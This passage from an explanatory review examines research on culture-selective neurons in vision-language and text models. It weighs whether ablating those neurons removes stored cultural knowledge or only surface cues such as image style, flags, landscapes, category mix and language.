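A 5.5-point drop in a single culture could therefore be anything from almost no effect to a loss of about 11 points. Averaging over 25 cultures reduces the standard error to at most about 0.6 points, so the average drops in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B are very unlikely to be due to chance. In LLaVA, the standard error could be as large as 0.5 points, so a gap of −0.76 points might be due to chance.

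The estimate accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test half. A different split would also have changed which neurons were selected, and the researchers report one split and one random set. The halves are not always comparable. Pangea-7B answered 34% of the Sri Lankan questions correctly in the first half and 62% in the second, a difference of more than four standard errors, which would be very unlikely if the split was random.

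The first version of the paper includes results for individual cultures. In Pangea-7B, ablating ConAct neurons lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for Romania, where 27 of 151 answers changed, with a net loss of 17 correct ones. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points for Ireland, where 34 of 163 answers changed, with a net loss of 14. Both drops are more than twice their standard errors. But Zhao and colleagues chose them from a list of 25 because they were large, so chance has probably exaggerated them.

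The results were less consistent for other cultures. Ablating the neurons selected for Egypt in Qwen2.5-VL-7B also markedly affected accuracy on the Oromo-language questions from Ethiopia. Accuracy on the Bulgarian questions and the Amharic-language questions from Ethiopia sometimes rose when the researchers ablated other cultures' neurons. Zhao and colleagues attribute Japan's unusual result in Pangea-7B to the small number of Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in the first half.

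### Smaller cultural groups

Some of the 25 groups combine very different places, so Zhao and colleagues also analyzed two of them in more detail, using ConAct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They treated each of the six Indian country–language pairs and each of the seven Spanish-speaking countries as a separate culture.

Within India, the selective effect mostly disappeared. Ablating the neurons selected for a group changed accuracy on that group's questions by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. The researchers take a 2.0-point drop for Hindi as a sign of relatively specific neurons, but this is a net loss of two correct answers out of 101 questions. The 4.0-point gain was for Marathi, although in the paper's main example, the tilgul question, a model loses the right answer to a Marathi question. With about 100 questions per group, neither the Hindi drop nor the Marathi gain is distinguishable from chance.

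The effects were larger among Spanish-speaking countries. When the researchers ablated each country's own neurons, accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Mexico and 5.1 for Chile. However, ablating another Spanish-speaking country's neurons often changed 7.5% to 12% of answers, compared with 12% for Chile's own. The researchers suggest that these countries share many features but also have distinct cues, such as "place-specific iconography and landscapes".

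Ablating neurons that respond to landscape could cause selective damage even if those neurons store no facts about a culture. The six Indian groups may share more scenery and objects with one another than Mexico does with Chile, which would explain why the effect is weaker within India. But stored cultural knowledge can also explain the weaker effect, since a model may use many of the same facts for Marathi and Hindi questions.

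### Where the neurons are

The position of the neurons could help decide between these readings. The first decoder layer receives the image vectors directly from the projector, so neurons there are more likely to respond to visual features. Geva and colleagues found that higher layers respond more to meaning, so later layers would be a more natural place to look for facts.

Zhao and colleagues are inconsistent about which layers contain the culture-selective neurons. In the introduction, they write that the neurons concentrate in mid-to-late layers. In the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, they report clusters in the first layer (layer 0) and in layers 6 to 8, with few of these neurons in deeper layers. In their closing summary, they place the clusters in early to mid layers.

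Part of the difference comes from the scoring methods, since the layer counts depend heavily on how the neurons were chosen. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ConAct spread its selections more evenly over the mid-to-late layers, while MAD tended to skip layers 15 to 18. In LLaVA, MAD selected more neurons in layers 15 to 24, while ConAct selected relatively more in layers 0 to 6.

*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that the neurons that matter for tasks such as captioning and reading text in images are mainly in layers 10 to 20 and beyond layer 25, and that many of them serve several tasks. This does not contradict the ConAct results, because ConAct looks for differences in activity, while this study looked for neurons that influence task performance. Together, the results suggest that the layers with the most culture-selective neurons are not necessarily the ones that contribute most to an answer.

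### From selective damage to stored knowledge

The case for stored knowledge can be set out as a short argument about a culture c:

1. The selected neurons are more active on inputs from c than on inputs from other cultures.
2. Ablating them lowers accuracy on c's questions more than on other cultures' questions.
3. Therefore, the neurons encode knowledge of c.

With ConAct, the first premise is true by construction, at least for the half of the data that the researchers used to select neurons. But the preference may be slight, as a simple calculation that is not in the paper shows. Every neuron has its highest activation probability for one of the 25 cultures, so on average 4% of neurons peak for each culture. Selecting 1% of all neurons for a culture therefore takes about a quarter of those that peak for it, however small their margins are. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this is about 5,300 out of 21,000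 neurons.

Small margins also arise by chance. Suppose a neuron's 25 activation probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, an average spread for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The highest would exceed the second highest by about 0.7 points on average, even if the neuron had nothing to do with culture. Many of the selected neurons may therefore have only a trivial preference for c. The selective damage on the second half of the data shows that at least some of them matter, but not how many.

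The second premise holds on average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B. It is doubtful for LLaVA and uncertain for most individual cultures.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that only neurons encoding knowledge of c can be more active on c's inputs and matter most for c's questions. But a detector for a surface cue can meet both conditions. If the cue is common in photographs from c, the detector will be more active on them, and if the model needs the cue to answer c's questions, removing the detector will harm those answers most.

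Ablating neurons that hold no facts about a country could still produce a result close to the one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of the questions about one country require the model to read a sign in the photograph, compared with 4% of the questions about other countries. Suppose also that the neurons help the model read lettering, and that ablating them lowers accuracy on the sign questions by 18 points. Accuracy would then fall by 5.4 points for that country (0.30 × 18) and by 0.7 points for the others (0.04 × 18).

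CVQA questions depend on the image, so a model can fail any of them because it has misread the photograph. Ablation could therefore lower accuracy without removing cultural knowledge, even though CVQA was designed to test that knowledge. The small effect on other cultures shows that the neurons are not needed for vision in general, but they could still help the model see things that are more common in one culture's photographs. Differences between cultures in image style or in the mix of question categories could also explain why ablation affects one culture more than others.

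The English prompts address a different risk, that of finding neurons that respond to particular languages. But the translated text still contains local names such as "Makar Sankrant", and signs in the photographs remain in their original language.

Zhao and colleagues write that they are looking for relative selectivity and do not imply that the neurons are "exclusively dedicated to culture". To explain why ablation sometimes raised accuracy, they suggest that some of the selected units capture spurious cues. They also changed "causal tests" in the first version of the abstract to "diagnostic tests" before publication. Their claim that the neurons have a causal role in processing cultural content is well supported for the two Qwen-based models, but it is also compatible with cue detection. Their further suggestion that cultural knowledge is partly encoded locally depends on the missing premise.

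### Related evidence from 2026

No other group appears to have published a replication of the experiment as of October 2026. The survey *CultureMINE* found few papers that use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to improve how language models handle culture. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cites the ablation result but studies when a model activates cultural knowledge rather than where it stores it.

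Research on language neurons tests the missing premise in a similar setting. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares neurons selected on normal text with neurons selected on shuffled text, which keeps the spelling but destroys the word order. In two Llama models, ablating the neurons in both sets did the most damage. The resulting errors in Hindi suggested that these neurons help the model combine pieces of words into correct spellings. Ablating the neurons selected only on normal text had weaker effects, and even improved the model's predictions for English and French.

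Those neurons were selective for a language, and the models depended on them, but much of what they contributed was spelling. An equivalent test for images would keep the visual features of a culture's photographs but require no knowledge of the culture.

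## Image style and object frequency

Photographs contain many clues to where they were taken, such as light, vegetation, roofs and shop signs, and a network can detect most of them without storing any facts about the place. The share of the neurons' selectivity that these clues can explain depends on how closely they follow the culture labels and how often the model needs them to answer.

### Visual cues in CVQA

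Romero and colleagues gathered 5,239 photographs for CVQA, an average of 134 for each country–language pair. They had 76 annotators, about two per pair, and their guidelines allowed at most three. One annotator's pictures are likely to come from the same phone camera and home town, and may show the same household objects. Annotators who had no suitable picture could take one from websites such as Wikimedia Commons, Flickr, Unsplash or Dollar Street, and Dollar Street covers only some countries. The mix of personal and web images differs between pairs, so a neuron that responds to phone-camera grain or stock-photo polish can happen to correlate with the culture label.

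Testing the neurons on a separate half of the questions doesn't remove this problem, because the same people supplied the photographs in both halves. CVQA also has an average of 1.98 questions per photograph, so if Zhao and colleagues divided the questions at random, about half of the test questions show a photograph that was also used to select neurons.

The source of a photograph seems to make little difference to accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older relative of the LLaVA model in the ablation study, correctly answered 48.8% of questions about personal photographs and 49.7% of those about web images. The comparison is rough because the food category has the most personal photographs, while public figures and pop culture has the fewest. Photographic style could explain why a neuron scores highly for culture selectivity, but it poorly explains the correct answers lost after ablation, since style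 seems to be of little use in answering the questions.

Landscape and architecture are more useful to a model, because questions about where a monument stands sometimes offer options from several countries. One example in the CVQA guidelines shows a group of statues in Ireland and offers Dublin, Paris, Cork and Berlin. A model that recognises only that the street looks Irish can rule out Paris and Berlin, then guess correctly half the time. Another example asks where the Aztec sun stone is on display. All four options are in Mexico, so recognising that the image looks Mexican doesn't help.

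Lettering identifies some cultures more clearly than others. Annotators had to blur text that would reveal the answer, but other signs could stay legible. In 13 of the 25 groups that Zhao and colleagues studied, the language uses the Latin alphabet, and Bulgaria, Mongolia and Russia share Cyrillic. A neuron that responds to Hangul, the Korean alphabet, could single out South Korea, but no neuron could identify Romania or Ireland by alphabet alone, though it might respond to particular accented letters. Yet these two countries had some of the largest drops in Pangea-7B, so script cannot be the whole explanation.

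Skin tone and clothing can also correlate with the culture label. Romero and colleagues asked annotators to anonymise the faces of people who were not public figures, which hides some information about appearance but leaves hands, hair and clothes visible. A school uniform or a sari can appear in a picture whose question is about something else, and a neuron that responds to it will count as culture-selective even if the clothing isn't needed to answer the question.

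### The weight of image tokens

The way Zhao and colleagues calculated activation probabilities heavily favors these visual cues over words. They excluded padding and the special markers around an image, and counted all remaining tokens equally. Their instructions to the model contain about 30 words. A CVQA question averages 7.6 words and each option 1.8, so the text totals around 45 words, or perhaps 80 tokens with unfamiliar names split up and the model's standard formatting included.

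The image takes up far more space. Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes one token from each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels becomes about 1,000 tokens. LLaVA-v1.6 uses up to 2,880 tokens for one image. With 80 text tokens, the image would account for about 93% of the count in the first case and 97% in the second. If s is the image's share, a neuron's activation probability for a culture c is:

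P(c) = s × P(c, image tokens) + (1 − s) × P(c, text tokens)

If s is 0.93, a neuron that fires on every text token in one culture's questions and nowhere else has a margin of only 0.07 under ConAct, even though no neuron could be more selective for that culture's text. A neuron that ignores text can match this margin by firing on 8% of the culture's image tokens and on no image tokens from other cultures. A neuron that fires only on the name "Makar Sankrant", which might be five tokens long, would have an activation probability of about 0.5% on the tilgul question. Its average over all the Indian questions would be close to zero, because most of them don't mention the festival.

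The count also gives more weight to large photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes more tokens from a bigger image, so doubling a photograph's width and height quadruples its weight, unless the researchers resized the photographs first. A few high-resolution pictures could then dominate a culture's score.

A neuron that fires on image tokens may respond to more than visual features, because later decoder layers may add information to the image vectors, such as an object's name or facts about it. But each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the image usually precedes the question, so the model processes the image tokens without any information from the question. A neuron that helps recall the festival only after the words "on which occasion" would fire on a few text tokens at most, and the score would almost certainly miss it. Calculating separate probabilities for image and text tokens would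 show how many of the selected neurons were selected because of the image.

### How much a model depends on the picture

If a model could answer most CVQA questions without the photographs, damage to its vision would not explain the drops after ablation well. A second annotator checked that each CVQA question required the image, but neither Romero and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report how accurate the models are without it.

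Results vary on two other datasets, neither of which is about culture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B ten attempts at each question in a large training set, without the images or videos. The model was right at least once on 33.4% of the image questions, which includes lucky guesses, and right all ten times on 1.0%.

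*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tests vision-language models (VLMs) on questions about everyday culture, with and without images. Twelve VLMs averaged 69.8% accuracy on the questions with images, compared with 54.0% and 52.0% on two text-only versions. The paper attributes the difference to additional culture-specific cues in the images. This fits the surface-cue explanation, but a picture may also help a model retrieve what it knows by showing an object that the text describes poorly.

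CVQA's answer options provide one indirect clue. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 49.6% with the four options shown. When Romero and colleagues hid the options and counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its answer, accuracy fell to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The result partly depends on this scoring method, since a model may give a short or common phrase a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the question. Even so, it suggests that this model relied heavily on comparing the picture with the options and could seldom produce the fact from the picture and question alone.

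Naming the country in the prompt made almost no difference to the models' scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 49.6% with the country and 48.3% without it, and four of the other five models did slightly worse when told the country in English. The photograph and the options may already reveal the country, or knowing the country may not help with most questions. If the second explanation is right, losing a culture-identity signal would make few answers wrong, and the selective damage would have to come from something more specific.

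### Differences in category mix

CVQA sorts its questions into ten categories, including food, vehicles, sports, and plants and animals. Romero and colleagues did not require the same number of questions in each category, because they expected cultural knowledge to vary between places. As a result, a neuron that responds to a whole category can look selective for a culture that has many pictures in that category.

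Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of the tokens in food images and on 10% of the tokens in all other images, wherever the pictures come from. Food makes up 70% of culture A's images and 30% of culture B's. If every image has the same number of tokens, the activation probabilities are:

P(A) = 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.31

P(B) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.19

The margin is 0.12, even though the neuron responds identically to A's food and B's. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation of a neuron's activation probability across cultures averages only about 0.015, so this neuron would appear extremely selective.

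In general, the margin is the difference in food share multiplied by the difference in firing rate, here 0.40 × 0.30. Much smaller differences can matter. If the share of images showing food is 10 percentage points higher for A than for B, and the neuron's firing rate is 15 points higher on tokens in food images than in other images, the margin is 0.015, as large as the average spread.

ConAct gives some protection because it compares the top culture with the runner-up. If 65% of culture C's images show food, the neuron's probability for C is 0.295, and the ConAct margin for A shrinks from 0.12 to 0.015. MAD would still give the neuron a high score for A if most of the other cultures resembled B. But with 25 cultures, one will have the largest share of food images, and its lead may be large enough for ConAct to select some food neurons.

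Scoring within categories removes the effect in this example. The neuron's probability is 0.40 for both cultures on food images and 0.10 for both on other images, so the margin is zero in both cases. Scoring within categories needs more data than CVQA provides, though. Pangea-7B's scores are based on about 22 Japanese questions, which would leave about two per category.

Using only correctly answered questions also changes the mix of topics. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 58.9% of the questions about people and everyday life correctly but only 45.4% of those about food. If a culture had equal numbers of both, people and everyday life would account for 56.5% of the questions in its score and food for 43.5%. The shift would vary between cultures, since a model may recognise Japanese food better than Mongolian food.

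Category mix explains high scores better than it explains selective damage. Suppose that ablating the food neuron costs the same number of points on food questions from any culture and nothing on other questions. A would lose 2.3 times as much accuracy as B, because it has 2.3 times the share of food questions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating the neurons selected by ConAct did almost nine times as much damage to a culture's own questions as to other cultures' questions, and ablating those selected by MAD did about 3.5 times as much. Ten broad categories could hardly produce a ratio of nine for 25 cultures at once, though that ratio is uncertain because ablation corrected some answers as well as spoiling others.

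Narrow visual features could produce culture selectivity more easily than broad ones. For example, a neuron that detects the shape of a clay tagine might respond to many Moroccan pictures and almost nothing else. Measuring selectivity within the food category would not remove this effect, since the tagine belongs to that category. If the neuron also made the model more likely to output the word "tagine", it would store the object's name as well.

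### Frequency in the training data

How often an object appears in the test photographs is a pure confound, because it can raise a neuron's score without changing the model's knowledge. How often it appears in the training data is harder to interpret, because it can improve both detection and knowledge. A model trained on millions of captions and recipes that mention sushi may detect it from more angles, but it has also had more chances to learn what sushi contains and when people eat it.

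Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced these associations in OLMo-7B, a text model with public training data. They prompted it to write about food and clothing for 110 cultures and used the training documents to judge whether each item it produced was memorised. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some rare cultures. It also tended to produce extremely common items regardless of the culture named in the prompt.

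The memorised items come close to stored cultural knowledge as defined here, since the model supplies a dish that the prompt does not mention. But when the model gives the same very common dish for many cultures, its answer reflects the dish's overall frequency rather than a link to a place. Both can happen in one model, so a correct answer about a famous dish is weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than a correct answer about an obscure one. The findings apply only to OLMo-7B's data. The developers of Qwen and Mistral have not published their pretraining data, so outside researchers can't trace the associations of the three VLMs in the ablation study in the same way.

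Models also favour well-represented countries in image tests. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, asked ten VLMs to name dishes shown on a plain white background and the country most closely associated with each. When the models were wrong, they often gave India or China for African and Asian dishes, and the United States for European and North American ones. These errors look like default guesses for dishes the models don't know. They can't be responses to scenery, because the images had none.

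A model can also get the country right without knowing the object. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* tested four small open models, of up to about 4 billion parameters, on 100 generated images from 25 Indian categories. The models' average accuracy on the country ranged from 84% to 99.9%, but their accuracy on the item's name dropped sharply for classical instruments such as the veena and the tabla, for the dance form kathak, and even for well-known dishes such as butter chicken. Every image is Indian, however, so a model that always answered "India" would score 100% on the country. Image generators may also exaggerate the features that make a scene look Indian. The result is good evidence that these models didn't know the names, but weaker evidence that they recognized the country from the picture.

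*When East Asia Loses Its Names* examines a related error in captions for images of Chinese, Japanese and Korean artefacts. In what the paper calls the "Neighborhood Effect", a model assigns an artefact from a less well-represented country to a similar but more dominant neighbour. Models also replaced the country with broader labels such as "Asian", which the paper calls cultural generalization.

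The researchers then followed the probabilities of the relevant words through the models. They linked naming the wrong neighbour to errors in the vision encoder or in the early representation that combines image and text. They more often linked the vague label to later layers of the language model, when the model was uncertain about the culture. This matters for the ablation study because Zhao and colleagues recorded only decoder neurons. If the encoder already represents a Korean bowl as Japanese, a decoder neuron that looks selective for Japan may only be responding to what the encoder passed on. The analysis did not remove any components, so it shows where the errors appear but not which neurons cause them.

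### Pictures with conflicting cues

In an ordinary photograph, the surface cues and the object usually point to the same culture, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them the model used. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, tested models on fire-themed cultural images and concluded that models that appear to understand a culture are often matching superficial patterns. A more direct test uses pictures that combine an object from one country with cues from another. Such tests measure the behavior of whole models, so they can show that a model relies on a cue, but not that its culture-selective neurons detect that cue.

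Kim and colleagues built about 23,000 of these pictures from 247 dishes and 50 backgrounds. They started with each dish on a white background, then added another dish beside it, a street or landmark behind it, or both. Image-editing models blended the parts, and people checked the results. The tested models had to name the target dish and its country, and the question stayed almost the same throughout.

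Adding a background lowered accuracy at naming the country by 14 percentage points, much more than adding a second dish did. Accuracy at naming the dish fell by at most 8 points in any condition. Averaged over the models and types of mixed picture, 15% of answers switched to the country of the added dish or scene, and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. Clutter alone would make answers worse without steering them towards a particular place.

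The researchers also tried adding culture-neutral objects (an apple, a car, scissors and a teddy bear). Compared with these objects, cultural additions generally led to similar or lower accuracy and less consistent answers in Gemini 2.5 Pro. This control is incomplete because the neutral objects are single items, while the most disruptive additions were whole scenes, and the editing that blended a dish into a street may have altered the dish. A fairer comparison would place the same dish in a culturally neutral street.

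Accuracy was highest when the dish and its surroundings came from the same country. In a separate set of 100 real photographs of several dishes, models did best when all the dishes came from one country, worse when they saw each dish alone, and worst when the dishes came from different countries. Most CVQA photographs resemble the same-country case, so background cues may contribute to many of the correct answers that Zhao and colleagues used to select neurons.

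Adding a background was more likely to change a model's answer when the model had been unsure of the dish on a white background, but it also changed some answers that had been consistent. Further training on mixed pictures made one open model, Ovis2.5-9B, less dependent on the background. Its accuracy on dishes with a background rose from 5.7% to 8.6%, which is still very low.

Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, used much smaller changes. They took images of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments and pasted a flag into one corner, a picture of a landmark into another, or both. Neither addition took up more than 20% of the image's width or height. The models had to name the item and its country of origin. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models when the flag or landmark belonged to a country close to the item's own.

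| Model | Country, original image | Country, landmark added | Country, flag added | Item name, original image | Item name, flag added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 66.7 | 63.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 55.0 | 34.1 | 65.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3 | 47.4 | 19.4 | 42.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9 | 38.4 | 8.1 | 32.9 | 19.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.0 | 21.8 | 7.6 | 12.3 | 6.2 |

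Adding a neighbouring country's flag to the corner of the image reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 37 percentage points on the country but only 13 on the item's name. With the flag present, it named 19.9% of the items correctly but only 8.1% of the countries, so it gave the right name and the wrong country in at least 11.8% of the images. In these cases, the model recognised the item, but the flag overrode whatever link it had between the item and its origin. When it got the country wrong, it gave the flag's country 94% of the time.

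When the flag came from a country far from the object's own, GPT-5 still named the right country for 64.5% of the images, almost as many as without a flag. Flags misled it mainly when they were plausible for the object, which suggests that its answers depended on both the flag and the object. Qwen3-VL-8B named the right country for 10.4% of the images with a distant flag and 8.1% with a nearby one, so its answers followed the flag almost regardless of the object.

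A flag is an unusually explicit cue, especially when the model is asked for the country of origin. The small landmarks are more like the scenery in a typical CVQA photograph, and they lowered accuracy much less. Landmarks had a larger effect when the researchers used an image generator to place the item in a new setting. Qwen3-VL-8B then named the right country for only 26.1% of the items shown with a landmark from a nearby country. The researchers rated a sample of 130 generated images at 4.49 out of 5 for realism, but changes to the item itself may still account for some of the drop.

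In both studies, Qwen3-VL models were among the most likely to follow an added cue. They succeed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the largest self-cross gap in the ablation study, but neither study tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its mixed pictures.

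## Separating culture from language

In running text, the strongest cue to a culture is usually the language. Namazifard and Galke's text collection, MUREL, groups texts by language community, so its culture and language labels coincide. A neuron that responds to Persian verb endings would be active on the Persian texts and silent on the German, Russian and Chinese ones, and so would a neuron that responds to descriptions of Iranian customs. Ablation doesn't distinguish the two, because removing either neuron makes the model worse at Persian texts without affecting its performance on the others.

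### Subtracting the language neurons

Namazifard and Galke tried to solve this problem by finding the language neurons first and removing them from the list. They applied LAPE, the entropy score for language neurons, to 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They then applied the same formula to 10 million tokens per culture from MUREL, and called the result CAPE (culture activation probability entropy). Each time, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the lowest entropy. For Persian, the "pure" culture neurons are the ones left after a subtraction:

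pure neurons = (Persian neurons found on MUREL) − (Persian neurons found on Wikipedia)

A neuron that responds to any Persian text should be selective on both collections, while one that responds only to cultural content should be selective only on MUREL.

The experiments used four models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Both language and culture neurons were mainly in the upper layers, although Llama-2-7b, whose training text was mostly English, had a second, smaller cluster near the bottom. In Llama-3.1-8b, ablating the pure neurons did about 76.3% as much damage as ablating all of the culture neurons. Ablating one culture's neurons did little harm to performance on other cultures' texts, and ablating random neurons had a negligible effect.

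Namazifard and Galke conclude that a large share of cultural knowledge is stored in neurons largely independent of language processing. They also report no "generic" neurons shared by all six cultures, and infer that cultural representations are highly specific. However, their method could hardly have found such neurons, because it kept only the neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that fires equally often for all six cultures has the highest possible entropy.

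The results for Qwen2.5-7b also call for caution because the search apparently covered less than a fifth of the model's MLP neurons. The paper reports 100,352 neurons for this model, which is 28 layers times 3,584, the length of the vector that represents each token. The MLP block's inner vectors are more than five times as long.

### Perplexity as a measure of damage

The damage in these experiments is a rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

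perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(token | all earlier tokens) )

Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity can rise by the same amount whether ablation removes a cultural fact or makes the model slightly less fluent, because it weights every token equally and few tokens in a text depend on a fact about a culture. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and only one of them, the name of a festival, requires cultural knowledge. If ablation destroys that knowledge and the name's probability falls to 0.01, perplexity rises from 10 to about 11.2. It rises by about the same amount if ablation leaves the knowledge intact but reduces fluency enough to lower every token's probability to 0.089.

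Fluency matters especially for MUREL, which contains slang, proverbs, poetry, dialect, and dialogues with different levels of politeness. A model predicts such texts better if it has learned their spelling, word order and vocabulary, even if it has learned nothing about the society that produced them.

The rewritten survey answers in MUREL test cultural knowledge less directly than they seem to. Namazifard and Galke treated each response as a separate cultural assertion. For example, a German question about the role of family, with the options "important" and "unimportant", became "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). If the opposite statement is also in the collection, a model gets credit for predicting both, whichever answer most Germans give.

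Perplexity also makes the 76.3% figure harder to interpret. The neurons shared by language and culture don't necessarily account for the other 23.7%, because perplexity is an exponential and the effects of two ablations don't simply add up. Suppose that removing either half of a set of neurons multiplies perplexity by 1.5, from 10 to 15, and that removing both halves multiplies it by 2.25, to 22.5. Removing either half alone then produces 40% of the total rise, and the remaining 20% appears only when both are removed.

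### What the subtraction misses

The subtraction classes each neuron as either a language neuron or not. In Llama-3.1-8b, a 1% cut-off selects about 4,590 neurons, so a neuron ranked 4,600th on Wikipedia is excluded, even though it may be almost as selective as those just above it. If it ranks slightly higher on MUREL and makes the cut-off there, it counts as a pure culture neuron. Le and Li found that specialised neurons contribute disproportionately to one language while remaining part of the computation that all languages share, and a yes-or-no list fits such gradual specialisation poorly.

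*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* shows that LAPE's list is also incomplete. By comparing full distributions of activation values, it found 1,983 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that LAPE had not selected. Disabling these neurons together did almost three times as much damage to their own languages as disabling the 3,598 that only LAPE had selected. But most of them are probably not among the pure culture neurons. LAPE misses many of them because it counts only activations above zero, and CAPE would tend to miss them for the same reason. Neurons close to the cut-off are more likely to have contaminated the pure culture set.

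Another source of contamination is that MUREL differs from Wikipedia in more than culture. Encyclopedia articles are formal and impersonal, while MUREL includes conversations and slang. Its sources also include Swiss German dialect data and classical Chinese poems, whose grammar differs greatly from that of a modern Chinese encyclopedia article.

A made-up example shows how a neuron for a register could pass the test. Suppose that a neuron fires on 80% of the tokens in informal German and on 1% of all other tokens. Informal German makes up 2% of German Wikipedia and half of the German part of MUREL. The activation probabilities for German are then:

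Wikipedia: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.026

MUREL: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.01 ≈ 0.41

If the probability is 0.01 for each of the other five languages, the neuron's entropy is 1.70 on Wikipedia, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six languages, and 0.52 on MUREL. LAPE would not select the neuron, but CAPE might well. The subtraction would then label it a pure neuron for German culture, even though it detects only a way of writing German.

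Neurons of this kind seem to exist. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron that responds to Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes in religious or formal contexts. A collection with many religious texts would activate it more than an encyclopedia would. The paper also found that language-specific neurons are numerous and spread throughout the model, and that no single neuron controls the output language. It suggests that these neurons may handle subcategories of a language, such as one part of speech. If so, the kind of text would affect which of them reach the top 1%.

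The subtraction can also remove too much. Persian Wikipedia probably has more articles about Iranian poets, towns and holidays than the other five Wikipedias do. A neuron that helps recall facts about Iran could therefore count as a language neuron on Wikipedia text, and the subtraction would discard it. The 56.7% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of culture neurons that are independent of language.

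Namazifard and Galke did not test how many neurons survive the subtraction when culture plays no special role. One such test would replace MUREL with ordinary news reports in the same six languages. If half of the selected neurons still survived, the 56.7% figure would be weak evidence that the neurons are specific to culture.

### The attempted replication

Yamamoto and colleagues ran the published code for LAPE and CAPE on gemma-3-12b-it, a version of one of the models in the original study. The table shows how many neurons they found, with the last column calculated from their counts.

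| Language | Language neurons (Wikipedia) | Culture neurons (MUREL) | Pure neurons left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 914 | 412 | 60 | 15% |
| German | 1,087 | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| Russian | 1,157 | 810 | 221 | 27% |
| Persian | 1,115 | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| English | 773 | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Chinese | 2,440 | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

The subtraction removed more than four fifths of the culture neurons for Danish and German. Across the six rows, 3,731 of 7,373 neurons (51%) remain, close to the original average of 56.7%. But Chinese and English account for 83% of those, so a single average does not show how few are left for the other cultures.

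The sizes of the two sets also affect the share. MUREL yielded 3,897 Chinese neurons and Wikipedia only 2,440. Even if every Wikipedia neuron had also been on the MUREL list, 1,457 Chinese neurons would have survived the subtraction. For Danish, the Wikipedia set was more than twice as large as the MUREL set, so the subtraction could in principle have removed every culture neuron.

The ablation results partly matched those of the original study. Removing the language neurons or the full set of culture neurons raised perplexity most on texts in the matching language. Removing the pure culture neurons had little effect on any of the texts, whereas Namazifard and Galke had found that removing them caused most of the damage. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons CAPE selects are really language neurons.

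They also tested the ablated model on questions about culture, which the original study had not done. They used BLEnD and two other benchmarks: CulturalBench, which has multiple-choice questions about 45 countries, and NormAd, which asks whether a person's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. All the questions were in English. Ablating the language neurons, the culture neurons or the pure neurons did not significantly change the scores.

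These benchmarks are sensitive to neuron damage, so a lack of sensitivity does not explain the result. Yamamoto and colleagues used a different selection method to find 2,667 neurons for China in the same model, and ablating them lowered accuracy on BLEnD's questions about China more than on questions about any other country. Ablating CAPE's larger set of 3,897 Chinese neurons barely affected the answers. If CAPE's neurons stored facts about China, at least some of those facts should have been useful for English questions.

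One possible explanation for the failed replication is that it used a different version of Gemma. Namazifard and Galke used the base version, which was trained only to predict text, while the replication used a version trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that language-selective neurons in instruction-tuned models are mostly in the final layers, while earlier research had found them in both the first and last layers. Further training may therefore change which neurons the scores select. This explanation is incomplete because Namazifard and Galke had already found that the selected neurons were concentrated in the upper layers of their multilingual base models.

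Yamamoto and colleagues also mention that settings such as the context length, the amount of text the model reads at once, may have differed. With short passages, the model processes a larger share of the tokens before it has read enough to pick up the topic, which could make topic-related neurons harder to find. Repeating the test on the base model with the original settings would show whether either difference matters. This should take little computing time, since the original study used at most 280 hours on single graphics processors for all four models.

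The December 2025 version of the original paper has a slightly more cautious abstract. Namazifard and Galke first wrote that culture neurons can be modulated "independently" of language neurons, then changed this to "largely independently". The abstract doesn't mention the replication.

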